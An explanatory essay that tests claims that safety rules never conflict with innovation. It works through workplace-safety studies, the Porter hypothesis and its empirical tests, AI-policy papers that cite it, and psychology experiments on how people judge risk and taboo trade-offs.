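# Win-win claims about safety and innovation, and how they affect recognition of safety's costs

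## What the no-conflict claim says and what safety can cost

Safety policy consists of the laws, standards and voluntary practices that governments and firms use to try to keep products, workplaces and technologies from hurting people. Innovation means developing and spreading new products and methods. Officials and executives very often say that the two do not conflict. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, said that innovation and safety "go hand in hand". Heidi King, deputy head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, told a transport conference that it must be possible to achieve road safety without stifling innovation, according to the trade magazine ITS International, in *NHTSA* (2018).

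A no-conflict claim, also called win-win rhetoric, is a statement that nobody has to trade a safety measure against innovation, speed or profit. A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another. A safety cost is anything people give up to get safety, and money is only the most visible part of it. If a no-conflict claim is true of some measure, there is little reason to hesitate over adopting the measure, but if it is false, somebody is giving something up and the people who decide may never ask who.

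### Four statements under one slogan

Breton's phrase is the never-conflict version. It has no conditions, so a single safety rule that hindered innovation would refute it, and speakers tend to retreat from it when they explain themselves. In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech, the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton promised to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals" and called them partners. Within a few paragraphs, he said that in AI, at its present stage, the trade-off between regulation and innovation is "smaller than you might think". Even a small trade-off contradicts the never-conflict claim and raises the question of how large it is.

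One version of the no-conflict claim admits that safety has costs now but holds that later benefits will make up for them. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*, a November 2024 speech, Raimondo argued that AI safety breeds trust, trust speeds adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation. Each step is a factual claim that could be wrong. She also said that nobody should release an AI system without certifying that it is safe, and that finding cures for cancers one year sooner could save millions of lives. If certification delayed those cures by a year, millions of people could die who would otherwise have been saved.

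People have tested the claim that safety pays for itself most directly in workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers employers a calculator called "$afety Pays". As OSHA describes it, the tool takes a company's profit margin and the average cost of an injury, adds a multiplier for indirect costs, and works out how much the company must sell to cover the total. At a 5% margin, a company needs $1 million in sales to cover an injury that costs $50,000 in total. The calculation doesn't include the cost of preventing the injury, so it can't show that prevention pays.

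OSHA has better evidence than its calculator. Its *Business Case for Safety and Health* cites a 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Michael Johnson, who compared randomly inspected California workplaces with similar uninspected ones. Over the next four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no sign that employment, sales or survival suffered. The study's design is strong, but most of the other items on OSHA's list are much weaker, such as a survey in which finance chiefs estimated their own returns, and success stories from firms that joined OSHA's programmes.

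A larger and longer study in Oregon had a different result. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Veltri and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations across 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces generally had lower odds of surviving and shorter lives. The organisations with the best prospects gained most from being unsafe. Co-author Anthony Veltri told Oregon State University that unsafe employers "gain an economic advantage". Both results can be right. The study of random inspections isolated the effect of a visit on a firm over four years, while the Oregon study compared safe and unsafe employers over decades, and those employers may have differed in other ways too. But anyone who claims that safety pays the employer as a general rule has to account for the Oregon findings.

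One version of the no-conflict claim is that safety rules are compatible with innovation if they are well designed. On the day California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, the California Governor's Office described it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) as "carefully designed" to add guardrails while continuing to spur innovation, though nobody could yet know whether it would. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose supporters on the project included Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, lists conditions for good design. A rule should address a real market failure, set ambitious goals, let firms choose their methods and give them enough time. Firms must also have a workable alternative to move to, because a rule that only makes existing activities more expensive is unlikely to raise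 productivity. People can check conditions like these before they see a rule's effects. Without such conditions the claim is circular, because any rule that slowed innovation would count as badly designed.

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Vice President Harris (2023) rejected "the false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation" and added that "we can and we must do both." At a conference in March 2025 she called it "an absolute false choice" (Tech Brew, 2025). Harris was right that nobody has to pick all of one and none of the other, but hardly anybody proposes that. The dispute is normally about how much of each to pursue.

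The phrase "false choice" has long had critics. In *Truth About a False Choice*, a 2011 column on Truthdig, Ruth Marcus complained that politicians use it to knock down extremes that no one defends, to pass off a hard decision as an easy one, or to wish a conflict away. As an example of the last, she cited George W. Bush's denial that the country had to choose between low taxes and a smaller deficit. She advised anyone who hears the phrase to "prepare to be snookered". E. J. Dionne answered in Commonweal that some choices really are false, because political camps force either/or decisions on voters who want some of both, and that it is useful to say so. That is a fair point, but his remedy was to find "the right balance", which means deciding how much of one thing to give up for the other.

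### What safety can cost, and who pays

| Kind of cost | A plain example | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A factory buys guards for its machines and trains staff to use them | The firm at first, then customers if prices rise |
| Enforcement | A government hires inspectors | Taxpayers |
| Time (the cost of delay) | A useful medicine waits a year for approval | Future users, who go without it that year |
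| Performance | A speed limiter makes a delivery van slower | The customer |
| Users' effort | Office workers type a second passcode at every log-in | The users, a few seconds at a time |
| Products never made | A start-up drops a device because it cannot afford the safety tests | Future users, who never hear of it, and the start-up |
| A new risk | A patient with stiff hands leaves the childproof cap off the pills | Whoever the new danger reaches, here a visiting child |

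Costs near the top of the table appear in invoices and payrolls, but most of those further down do not, and official accounting reflects this. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who estimate the effects of EU rules, has a category of "hassle costs" for needless waiting and annoyance. It says most assessments omit the category because it is poorly defined. The manual does list reduced innovation and forgone investments as costs to businesses and consumers, but it has no separate column for people who would have used a product that never appeared. In the US, a draft report on federal rules by OMB (2003), the White House budget office, asked the public how agencies might better forecast the costs of homeland security rules in time, convenience, privacy and productivity, which suggests the office had no settled method.

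The European manual also distinguishes a cost to society from a cost to one group. If a firm pays a fee to a regulator, the treasury gains what the firm loses, so the total doesn't change. If the firm spends the money on a machine guard, society has used up steel and labour. Both expenses matter to the firm, and under the manual, officials should report who won and who lost as well as the total. According to the manual, costs often fall on one group while benefits emerge slowly and spread across society. This gives the people who pay a reason to complain loudly, and officials a reason to speak mostly about the total.

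New risks created by a safety measure are the hardest to judge, because they are often speculative and convenient for people who already oppose the measure. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), a think tank's argument against slowing AI development, warns that less capable AI would also leave researchers with weaker tools for finding flaws and testing safeguards. This is a risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one danger increases another. The argument shows that such a loss is possible but does not measure it against the danger a slowdown would avert. The title is also a no-conflict claim, used here to support faster development.

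### Why both can rise, and when they stop

A production frontier is a curve that shows, for each amount of one good, the most of another good that the same resources can yield. Take an invented workshop with 100 working hours a week. An hour of production makes 2 units. Hours of checking catch dangerous defects, with diminishing returns: *h* hours catch 10√*h* of them. To catch *s* defects the workshop therefore needs *s*²/100 hours, and if it wastes nothing, its output *q* is

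*q* = 200 − *s*²/50

Now suppose the staff lose 20 hours a week looking for mislaid tools. They spend 25 hours on checking and 55 on production, so they catch 50 defects and make 110 units. The workshop is well inside the curve, which shows that it could make 150 units at that level of safety. A new safety manager has everyone hang the tools on a labelled board, which frees up the 20 hours. The workshop puts 11 of them into checking and 9 into production, and now it catches 60 defects and makes 128 units. The manager can truthfully say that safety and output have both gone up.

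The manager then asks the workshop to catch 70 defects. That takes 49 hours of checking, which leaves 51 for production, and output falls to 102. A tool board can't help this time, because there are no lost hours left to recover. Each additional defect caught also reduces output by more than the one before. Catching the first 10 reduces output by 2 units, while going from 60 to 70 reduces it by 26.

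The happy first step has a catch in it as well. With the tools in order, the workshop could have left checking alone and made 150 units, so the ten extra defects it caught cost 22 units that it could have had. Whether that counts as a cost of safety depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the owner would have bought a tool board anyway, it does. If only the push for safety made anyone notice the mess, the fair comparison is with the old 110 units, and the gain is real. (Whether rules really do wake firms up like this is the question behind the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's argument that strict environmental rules can spur innovation.)

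Invention can also move the curve. If a better lamp lets the inspectors catch 12√*h* defects in *h* hours, they need only 25 hours to catch 60 defects, which leaves enough time to make 150 units. The workshop can again increase both output and the number of defects caught until it reaches the new curve, where it has to choose between them as before.

### Worth its cost, and not costless

A safety measure is worth its cost if its benefits exceed what people give up for it, but it is costless only if nobody gives up anything. Most of the confusion in no-conflict claims comes from treating these as the same.

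A safety rule might cost a firm 10 million and save it 3 million, for example through fewer accidents on its own premises. A saving to the firm that must comply is called an offset. The rule also spares third parties, people who neither own the firm nor buy from it, 25 million of harm. Society has a net gain of 18 million, but the firm has a net loss of 7 million. The rule is well worth its cost, but it still has one. The firm may pass the 7 million on to its customers, or it may cancel a project, in which case the people who would have used the result lose out.

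If the firm would have spent the 7 million on research, the rule does compete with its innovation, so the never-conflict version is false here.

The claim that safety "pays for itself" is true if we count all of society's costs and benefits, but false if we count only the firm's. A minister who has the 28 in mind and makes this claim to executives is correct, but they will all think it is wrong because they will be thinking of their own firms.

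Supporters of well-designed rules would reasonably look for a cheaper way to provide the same protection. Suppose a more flexible rule protects people just as well and saves the firm the same 3 million, but costs it only 6 million. The firm's net loss drops from 7 million to 3 million. Better design has reduced the conflict, but it would remove it for the firm only if the savings covered the whole cost.

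"False choice" fits the example too, since the firm can comply and still invent things with the money it has left. But the phrase doesn't help anyone choose between this rule and a stricter one. If the stricter rule costs 16 million, saves the firm the same 3 million and spares third parties 28 million, society still comes out ahead by 15 million. A defender could therefore say that the country can have safety and a healthy industry. Yet the extra 6 million of cost adds only 3 million of protection, so the milder rule is better. To see this, someone has to ask how much protection the extra cost provides. In 1992 a US appeals court faulted NHTSA for dodging much the same question about fuel economy and crash deaths.

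### The opposite slogan

Many people make the opposite claim, that safety rules always hold back innovation. JD Vance, the US vice president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held its technology back, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts. News coverage often carries a weaker version. For example, Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported critics' warnings that AI regulation "could stifle innovation". The weaker version is easy to defend, but the claim that safety rules always hold back innovation is as sweeping as the claim that they never do, and it needs the same testing.

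Applied to the workshop, the slogan that safety always has a cost assumes that no tools are mislaid and that nobody will invent a better lamp. The California inspections are evidence against it, because injuries fell with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. In the example of the 10 million rule, the slogan is right about the firm's loss but omits the 25 million.

The law professor Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes the view that stricter digital rules inevitably hold back innovation, and the title uses the phrase that Marcus wanted to retire. Meyers and de Streel reject both slogans and give examples for each side. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in telecom networks after the EU made a single mobile standard, GSM, compulsory, but the EU's data protection law, GDPR, seems to have pushed firms away from radical innovation and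 towards small improvements. GSM was a compatibility standard and didn't require safer phones, so the example shows that regulation can help an industry but doesn't show that safety regulation does.

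## When a safety rule pays for itself: the Porter hypothesis and its tests

The best-developed argument that protection can pay for itself comes from pollution control, where economists have been testing it for thirty years. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made the case in a 1991 *Scientific American* essay. Porter and van der Linde (1995) gave the full version in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, arguing that strict, well-designed environmental rules can trigger innovation that may "partially or more than fully offset" the cost of complying.

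That phrase fits a rule whose savings repay a tenth of its cost as well as one that leaves the firm richer than before.

### How a firm could miss its own savings

The standard objection to the Porter hypothesis is that a profit-seeking firm has already chosen its most profitable option. Economists illustrate this with a joke that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because somebody would already have picked it up. On this view, a rule can only take options away, so it either leaves the firm's choice unchanged or forces it to choose something less profitable.

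Porter and van der Linde replied that firms miss many profitable opportunities. Their first evidence was Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised volunteer firms on saving electricity. Of the lighting upgrades those firms reported, nearly 80% paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining.

Firms sometimes miss these savings because they don't know about them. Porter and van der Linde describe a large chemical producer that thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. Managers can also know about a saving and still do nothing. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a review of two decades of research, collects several theories of why. In one, a manager who cares too much about the present keeps putting off the trouble of changing a process because the savings come later.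 In another, managers know the real cost of a cleaner technology, exaggerate it to their bosses and keep the difference. A rule that makes the technology compulsory leaves them less room to do so.

Other theories concern whole industries. If competitors can copy a new process cheaply, each firm does too little research and waits for another to go first. A rule that forces every firm to adopt a cleaner process can leave them all better off.

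These explanations call for different policies. If firms don't know about their waste, advice may be enough. Green Lights was voluntary, so although it is good evidence that firms miss savings, it is poor evidence that they need strict rules. Compulsion has a clearer advantage where firms are waiting for each other to act. Porter and van der Linde thought that strictness itself helps, since a lax rule lets a firm add a filter to the end of a pipe, while a strict one makes it rethink the process. They said only that savings "may rise even faster" than costs.

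Ambec and colleagues also describe a way for firms to profit from regulation without inventing anything. Limits on pollution can reduce an industry's output and raise its prices, which benefits existing firms if newcomers find it hard to enter. For those firms, the rule pays for itself through higher prices for their customers.

### A $2 billion saving on a $102 billion bill

Porter and van der Linde relied mostly on cases. When regulators made Dow Chemical close its wastewater evaporation ponds, the company spent $250,000 redesigning the process and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but the company found a reusable cleaner that improved average quality and lowered operating costs. The largest collection of cases came from INFORM, an environmental research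 group that studied 181 waste-prevention measures at 29 chemical plants and found that only one raised net costs. For the 27 measures with enough data, each dollar spent saved an average of $3.49 a year.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such offsets are special cases and "minuscule" next to the cost of pollution control. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures. According to the US Commerce Department, the country spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and got back less than $2 billion in offsets. Officials at Dow and three other firms on Porter and van der Linde's list all said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their companies, despite some savings. The critics added that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the US, it would be hard not to find some that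 had gained.

Porter and van der Linde conceded that no number of case studies could prove that companies can always offset the cost of regulation through innovation. They argued that only case studies could capture the benefits, because cost statistics include the price of a filter but miss savings spread across the factory. They have a point, since a firm knows what it paid for a scrubber but may never credit the scrubber rule with a better yield two years later. But to cover the cost of compliance in 1992, true savings would have to be more than fifty times the recorded ones. They also said that nobody had produced an opposing set of cases showing offsets to be unlikely. That argument is weak, because few people would read a case study about a factory that bought a filter and got nothing from it but cleaner air.

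The cases support Porter and van der Linde's claim that missed savings exist, but the national figures support their critics on the total size of those savings. Palmer and colleagues were not arguing against environmental rules. They thought a rule should justify its cost by the value of cleaner air and water to society, which it can do without being free.

### Weak, narrow and strong

In 1997 the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, who was one of the 1995 critics, split the hypothesis into versions that researchers could test separately. The weak version is that strict rules make firms innovate more, whether or not they profit from it. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a pollution tax, lead to more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. The strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying, so firms end up more competitive.

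The weak version has held up best, and Ambec and colleagues call the evidence for it "fairly clear and well established". Jaffe and Palmer found that when firms' pollution control costs rose by 1%, their research spending rose by 0.15%. They found no significant link between these costs and the total number of patents, but several studies that counted only environmental patents did find an increase. This may mean that rules partly move inventors from other problems to pollution. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, found that environmental rules generally increased green innovation. The weak version can therefore be true of a rule that reduces profits and crowds out other inventions.

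Most economists already believed the narrow version before Porter. The usual example is the US acid rain programme of 1990, which capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and let firms trade permits. Swift (1996), a lawyer at the Environmental Law Institute, credited the cap with very low compliance costs in the first full year and with encouraging investment in railways, which lowered the price of low-sulphur coal. Ambec and colleagues report that costs were well below the forecasts but that the programme still had a net cost. Sweden put a charge on nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992, and a study of 114 combustion plants there found large reductions at little or no cost.

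Zhang and colleagues present their results as support for the narrow version, yet they found that command-and-control rules, in which the state prescribes what firms must do, were the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, criticises an often-cited survey behind the narrow version. The survey recorded how important firms thought various policies were instead of how strict the policies were, and whether a firm had an environmental research budget instead of the size of that budget. Flexible rules probably reduce the cost of a given amount of protection, but whether they also produce more invention is less settled than policy papers tend to suggest.

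The same survey, of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, is the most direct test of the strong version. It covers each step from rules to innovation to business performance. Stricter rules went with more environmental innovation, which improved performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, and the innovation offset only part of that harm.

Most older studies, as Ambec and colleagues summarise them, also found that rules reduced productivity. One estimated that sulphur dioxide rules slowed productivity growth by 43% in US power generation in the 1970s. There were exceptions, such as oil refineries around Los Angeles, which were more productive than other US refineries despite stricter air rules. Most studies compared rules and productivity in the same year, which left firms no time to innovate in response. When researchers allowed for a delay in 17 Quebec manufacturing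 sectors, they found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. By the fourth year, the gains had more than made up for the loss.

In the broadest count, *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), Cohen and Tubb gathered over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was statistically insignificant, meaning that the effect was too small or the data too noisy to tell it apart from zero. Positive effects were more likely for states, regions and countries than for single plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version at the country level, but it could also mean that well-run countries tend to have both strict rules and productive economies. Even if they are right, a country can gain while particular firms lose, if workers and capital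 move from those firms to better uses.

Newer work has not settled the question. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had limited effect in developing ones. To test whether the taxes caused these gains, they used countries' past carbon emissions to predict their taxes. This method works only if past emissions affect productivity through taxes alone, which is hard to believe because emissions rise and fall with industrial output. The OECD, which compiles much of the data in this field, has called the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive.

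The best clue to when the strong version holds may be a Dutch study described in *Industrial symbiosis* (2024). Productivity rose when rules encouraged inventions that save resources, and tended to fall when the inventions were meant to reduce pollution. Porter and van der Linde's argument relies heavily on the idea that pollution is waste, and some of it is, such as solvent that a firm buys and then loses up a chimney. Memory-safe programming languages have a similar advantage because they prevent a whole class of bugs that programmers would otherwise spend time fixing. When a harm doesn't waste anything the firm paid for, the firm has less to recover by preventing it.

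### From a true finding to a slogan

Selection explains much of INFORM's result. It studied measures that chemical plants had already chosen to take, and companies seldom choose measures they expect to lose money on, so 180 successes out of 181 is about what one should expect. The plants' most common reason for acting was the cost of waste disposal, followed by regulation. A Canadian training programme called Enviroclub had an even better record, since all of its first 187 pollution-prevention projects were profitable. But each firm that joined had to carry out one profitable project, and a consultant helped find it. The programme shows that small firms overlook savings, but not what share of all possible pollution measures would pay, because nobody was testing the unprofitable ones.

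Ambec and colleagues cite a related explanation by the economist David Popp. A few inventions save a great deal, but the average one doesn't cover its research cost. Someone who collects success stories will therefore keep finding genuine ones, even if the rules have a net cost across the economy. Success can also be brief. Porter and van der Linde describe a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey where process changes raised yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, but they add in a footnote that the plant eventually closed.

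The order in which firms do things also matters. Suppose a factory loses 100 tons of solvent a year and buys solvent at $500 a ton. Each ton it captures saves $500 in purchases, but the remaining leaks get harder to reach.

| Solvent captured | Cost per ton | Firm's gain or loss on this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 tons | $200 | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Next 30 tons | $500 | $0 | +$12,000 |
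| Next 20 tons | $900 | −$8,000 | +$4,000 |
| Last 10 tons | $3,000 | −$25,000 | −$21,000 |

If a regulator requires a 90-ton cut and the firm ends up $4,000 ahead, the regulator can truthfully say that the rule paid for itself. But the firm lost $8,000 on the last 20 of those tons, which doesn't show in the average. If the regulator, encouraged by the result, then requires the remaining 10 tons, the firm ends up $21,000 behind. The average return on past measures is a poor guide to the return on the next one, because firms have usually taken the cheap measures first.

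A step that loses the firm money can still be worth its cost. If each ton of solvent does $600 of harm to the neighbours, the third step is worth its net cost of $400 a ton, but the last step, at $2,500 a ton, is not.

*Does Environmental Regulation Equal Environmental Protection?*, published in the early 1990s by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, applied this reasoning to American clean air policy. It accepted that the benefits of past clean air rules may have been twice their costs, but warned of diminishing returns from the 1990 law, which it expected to more than double annual spending of about $30 billion. Even with diminishing returns, the benefits of the new measures could still exceed their costs.

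### AI papers that borrow the argument

Writers on AI policy now cite this literature, but sometimes in a version that the evidence doesn't support. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the idea that countries must give up AI oversight to win a race, and calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest counterevidence. He describes the Porter hypothesis as the claim that well-designed standards trigger innovation that "more than offsets compliance costs". This is the strong version, and he treats it as established, although he writes more carefully in an earlier footnote that offsets may cover the costs partially or more than fully.

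Abiri's main evidence is a meta-analysis of 58 studies which, he writes, confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". His footnote cites Cohen and Tubb for the claim that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity, but they covered 103 publications and found that no significant effect was the most likely result. Zhang and colleagues covered 58 studies, so Abiri has probably mixed up the two papers. Their results do support the weak version, but they measured green innovation, not profits.

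Selection bias affects Abiri's evidence too. He credits California's electric car mandate with producing Tesla, the most successful company he could have picked. A fair test would include every carmaker under the mandate. He also reports that firms that completed successful testing in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms try out new products under supervision, drew 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Those firms were probably better than average to begin with. Another study he cites found a 15% rise in funding for participants.

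Abiri doesn't need the strong version, because he is disputing the claim that safety oversight always sacrifices competitiveness. The 2,000 estimates, most of which can't be told apart from zero, are decent evidence against that claim. He also admits that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which he says raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, attributes cases where regulation stifled progress to design flaws "rather than an inherent tension between rules and advancement". This claim is circular because it doesn't specify in advance what counts as good design. The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis avoids this problem by specifying the design.

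Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, are more careful about conditions. Their mathematical model has a company that makes a general-purpose AI system, a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard. A well-chosen standard that binds both companies can leave both better off than no rule, because it commits each to a level of safety that the other can rely on. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire. These results are theoretical and don't show how real firms behave. But the gain comes from companies being able to rely on each other, which carries over to AI more easily than savings on solvent do.

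## Why the claim persuades: experiments on how people judge trade-offs

Selective success stories help explain how a sincere person can come to say that safety pays, but not why so many listeners, who have no such stories, find the claim easy to believe. Psychologists have found that people tend to assume good qualities go together, and that they get angry with anyone who openly weighs a life against money.

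### Why useful things seem safe

The more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. Among products in use, however, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. A useful product may be dangerous, like a car, or safe, like a vaccine, but governments tend to ban dangerous products that do little good, though cigarettes are an exception.

In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. But participants might have been giving their overall opinion of the activity whichever question they were asked, so Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feelings caused the pattern (*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, 2000).

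In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as bicycles and pesticides. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which left them little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who saw more benefit always saw less risk. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. Among the students without a time limit, the correlation was statistically significant for only two items, cars and mobile phones. The sample was small, and when the researchers compared each student's own ratings across items, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

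The second experiment used just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. They rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. But the paragraphs shifted the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time, and when they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases.

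*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and Britain. The effect held in three of the four conditions.

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change found (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
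| The benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Efendic and colleagues did not test whether feelings cause the effect, and they think people may instead be inferring one quality from the other. They also cite a 2019 study that did not find the relationship.

Participants in these experiments judged technologies, not safety rules, so applying the results to no-conflict claims takes a further step. The top row of the table suggests how people could overlook a cost even when nobody hides it. Suppose a campaigner wants a new product held back for testing and describes its dangers accurately but leaves out its benefits. On these figures, the audience will also come to think the product less useful, and so will see less to lose by waiting. Respondents are in much the same position when an opinion poll asks only whether AI is developing too fast. Conversely,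 if a company describes only its product's benefits, its customers will see less need for the tests.

### Weighing a life against money

People do notice some costs but object to anyone counting them. A taboo trade-off sets something a community treats as sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that if someone asks how much money your children are worth, you will probably find the question itself offensive.

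Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In some versions he decides quickly and easily, and in others only after much thought. The researchers combined the participants' ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

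The score was 1.5 when Robert chose Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he did so after long thought, although Johnny got the same operation in both cases. It was highest, at 5.7, when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital.

Other participants read that Robert had only one liver for two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. Participants judged Robert more favorably when he decided slowly, with a score of 3.2, than when he decided quickly, with a score of 4.4 (lower scores were better).

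This is a problem for any official who has to publish an impact analysis, which estimates a rule's costs and benefits. The analysis shows that someone spent a long time thinking about money and lives, which is what participants disliked in Robert even when he saved the child. An official who says there is no conflict sounds more like the Robert who chose at once.

Not every safety cost provokes this reaction, and not everyone has it. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about various purchases. Buying votes, body organs or adoption rights produced an average outrage score of 4.48, compared with 2.68 for things like houses and food. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of them. Weighing the costs of a safety rule may not break a taboo if the rule costs only money and prevents only property damage.

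Refusing to compare options can lead to worse outcomes. McGraw, Davis and colleagues, in *The price of not putting a price on love*, found that people buying for weddings and funerals looked less for cheaper items and were less willing to negotiate. In *Attending to Moral Values*, a review of this research, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe a choice about a dam. Opening it would wipe out two species of fish but save twenty others downstream, and a fair number of people who thought nature should never be traded off would leave it shut. They give more weight to the harm they would cause by acting than to the larger harm they allow by doing nothing. Someone who thinks this way will tend to overlook the harm from delay, because all of it happens while nobody acts.

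### Taking the anger out

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who refuse a taboo trade-off often give way when someone reframes it as a routine or a tragic one. In one of his experiments, described by Iliev and colleagues, people who firmly opposed a market in body organs learned that it would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help with buying organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. After that, 40% of them changed their minds. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by an admirer of Tetlock's work, stresses the 60% who still objected.

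This experiment changed the proposal as well as its wording, although researchers often cite it as evidence for the power of wording. The new version of the market included help for the poor, and some of the 40% may have had sensible objections that the new terms met.

Robert's case allows a purer test because the wording can change while the facts stay the same. His hospital could have spent the $1 million on other patients, so he could truthfully say he was choosing between Johnny and several people whose names he doesn't know. That turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one and makes it easier to see what is given up. A no-conflict claim can also remove the anger, but it does so by denying that anybody loses out. In safety policy the tragic wording is often more accurate, because delaying a medicine harms patients as well as shareholders.

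### The case for leaving the cost out

Some advocates might reply that they know about the cost and have good reason not to mention it. Their best evidence comes from experiments published in 2014 by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, on what they called solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast when the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and 55% did when it was green technology from the free market.

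Like conservatives, people who favoured gun control showed the effect. They played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

If an advocate opens with the cost of a safety rule, some of the audience will dislike the rule, decide that the danger is exaggerated and stop listening. If the advocate says the rule will cost nothing, the same people may consider the evidence of danger. If the danger is grave and the cost small, being a little vague about the cost could save lives.

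But the argument goes further than the experiments. Campbell and Kay varied whether the remedy suited the audience's politics, and did not test whether people doubt a problem more when they learn what its remedy costs. People can like a remedy even if it is expensive. The results are therefore better evidence for offering a remedy the audience finds acceptable, such as a flexible rule instead of a rigid one, than for hiding its cost.

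Some of the doubt may also be reasonable. If someone who has always wanted more regulation announces a danger that only regulation can fix, a listener has good reason to check the claim carefully. Denying the cost of regulation won't reassure that listener for long, because the affected firms will give their own estimate of it.

### Does candour win trust?

Tetlock's *Coping With Trade-Offs* describes experiments suggesting that politicians can lose support by admitting trade-offs. In one study, recounted in *Tetlock and Taboo*, researchers sorted students by their views on abortion and showed them politicians who took a position on it. Some politicians denied that there was any trade-off, while others admitted that the question was hard and that their opponents had legitimate concerns. The more complex a politician's reasoning, the less students on the politician's own side trusted and respected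 them, and students on the other side gave them almost no credit for it. Only students who were deeply torn themselves preferred the politicians who admitted the difficulty.

*Constraints* (2011), another blog summary of the chapter, describes a related experiment. Participants came to accept speeches that acknowledged trade-offs if the researchers had first reminded them of the ideal of a thoughtful statesman. Those who got no reminder disliked the speeches about as much as those primed to see politicians who admit trade-offs as opportunists.

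Abortion is close to a worst case because the two sides hold opposing sacred values. Some safety rules resemble it more than others. For example, few voters see their views on the price of seat belts as part of their moral identity.

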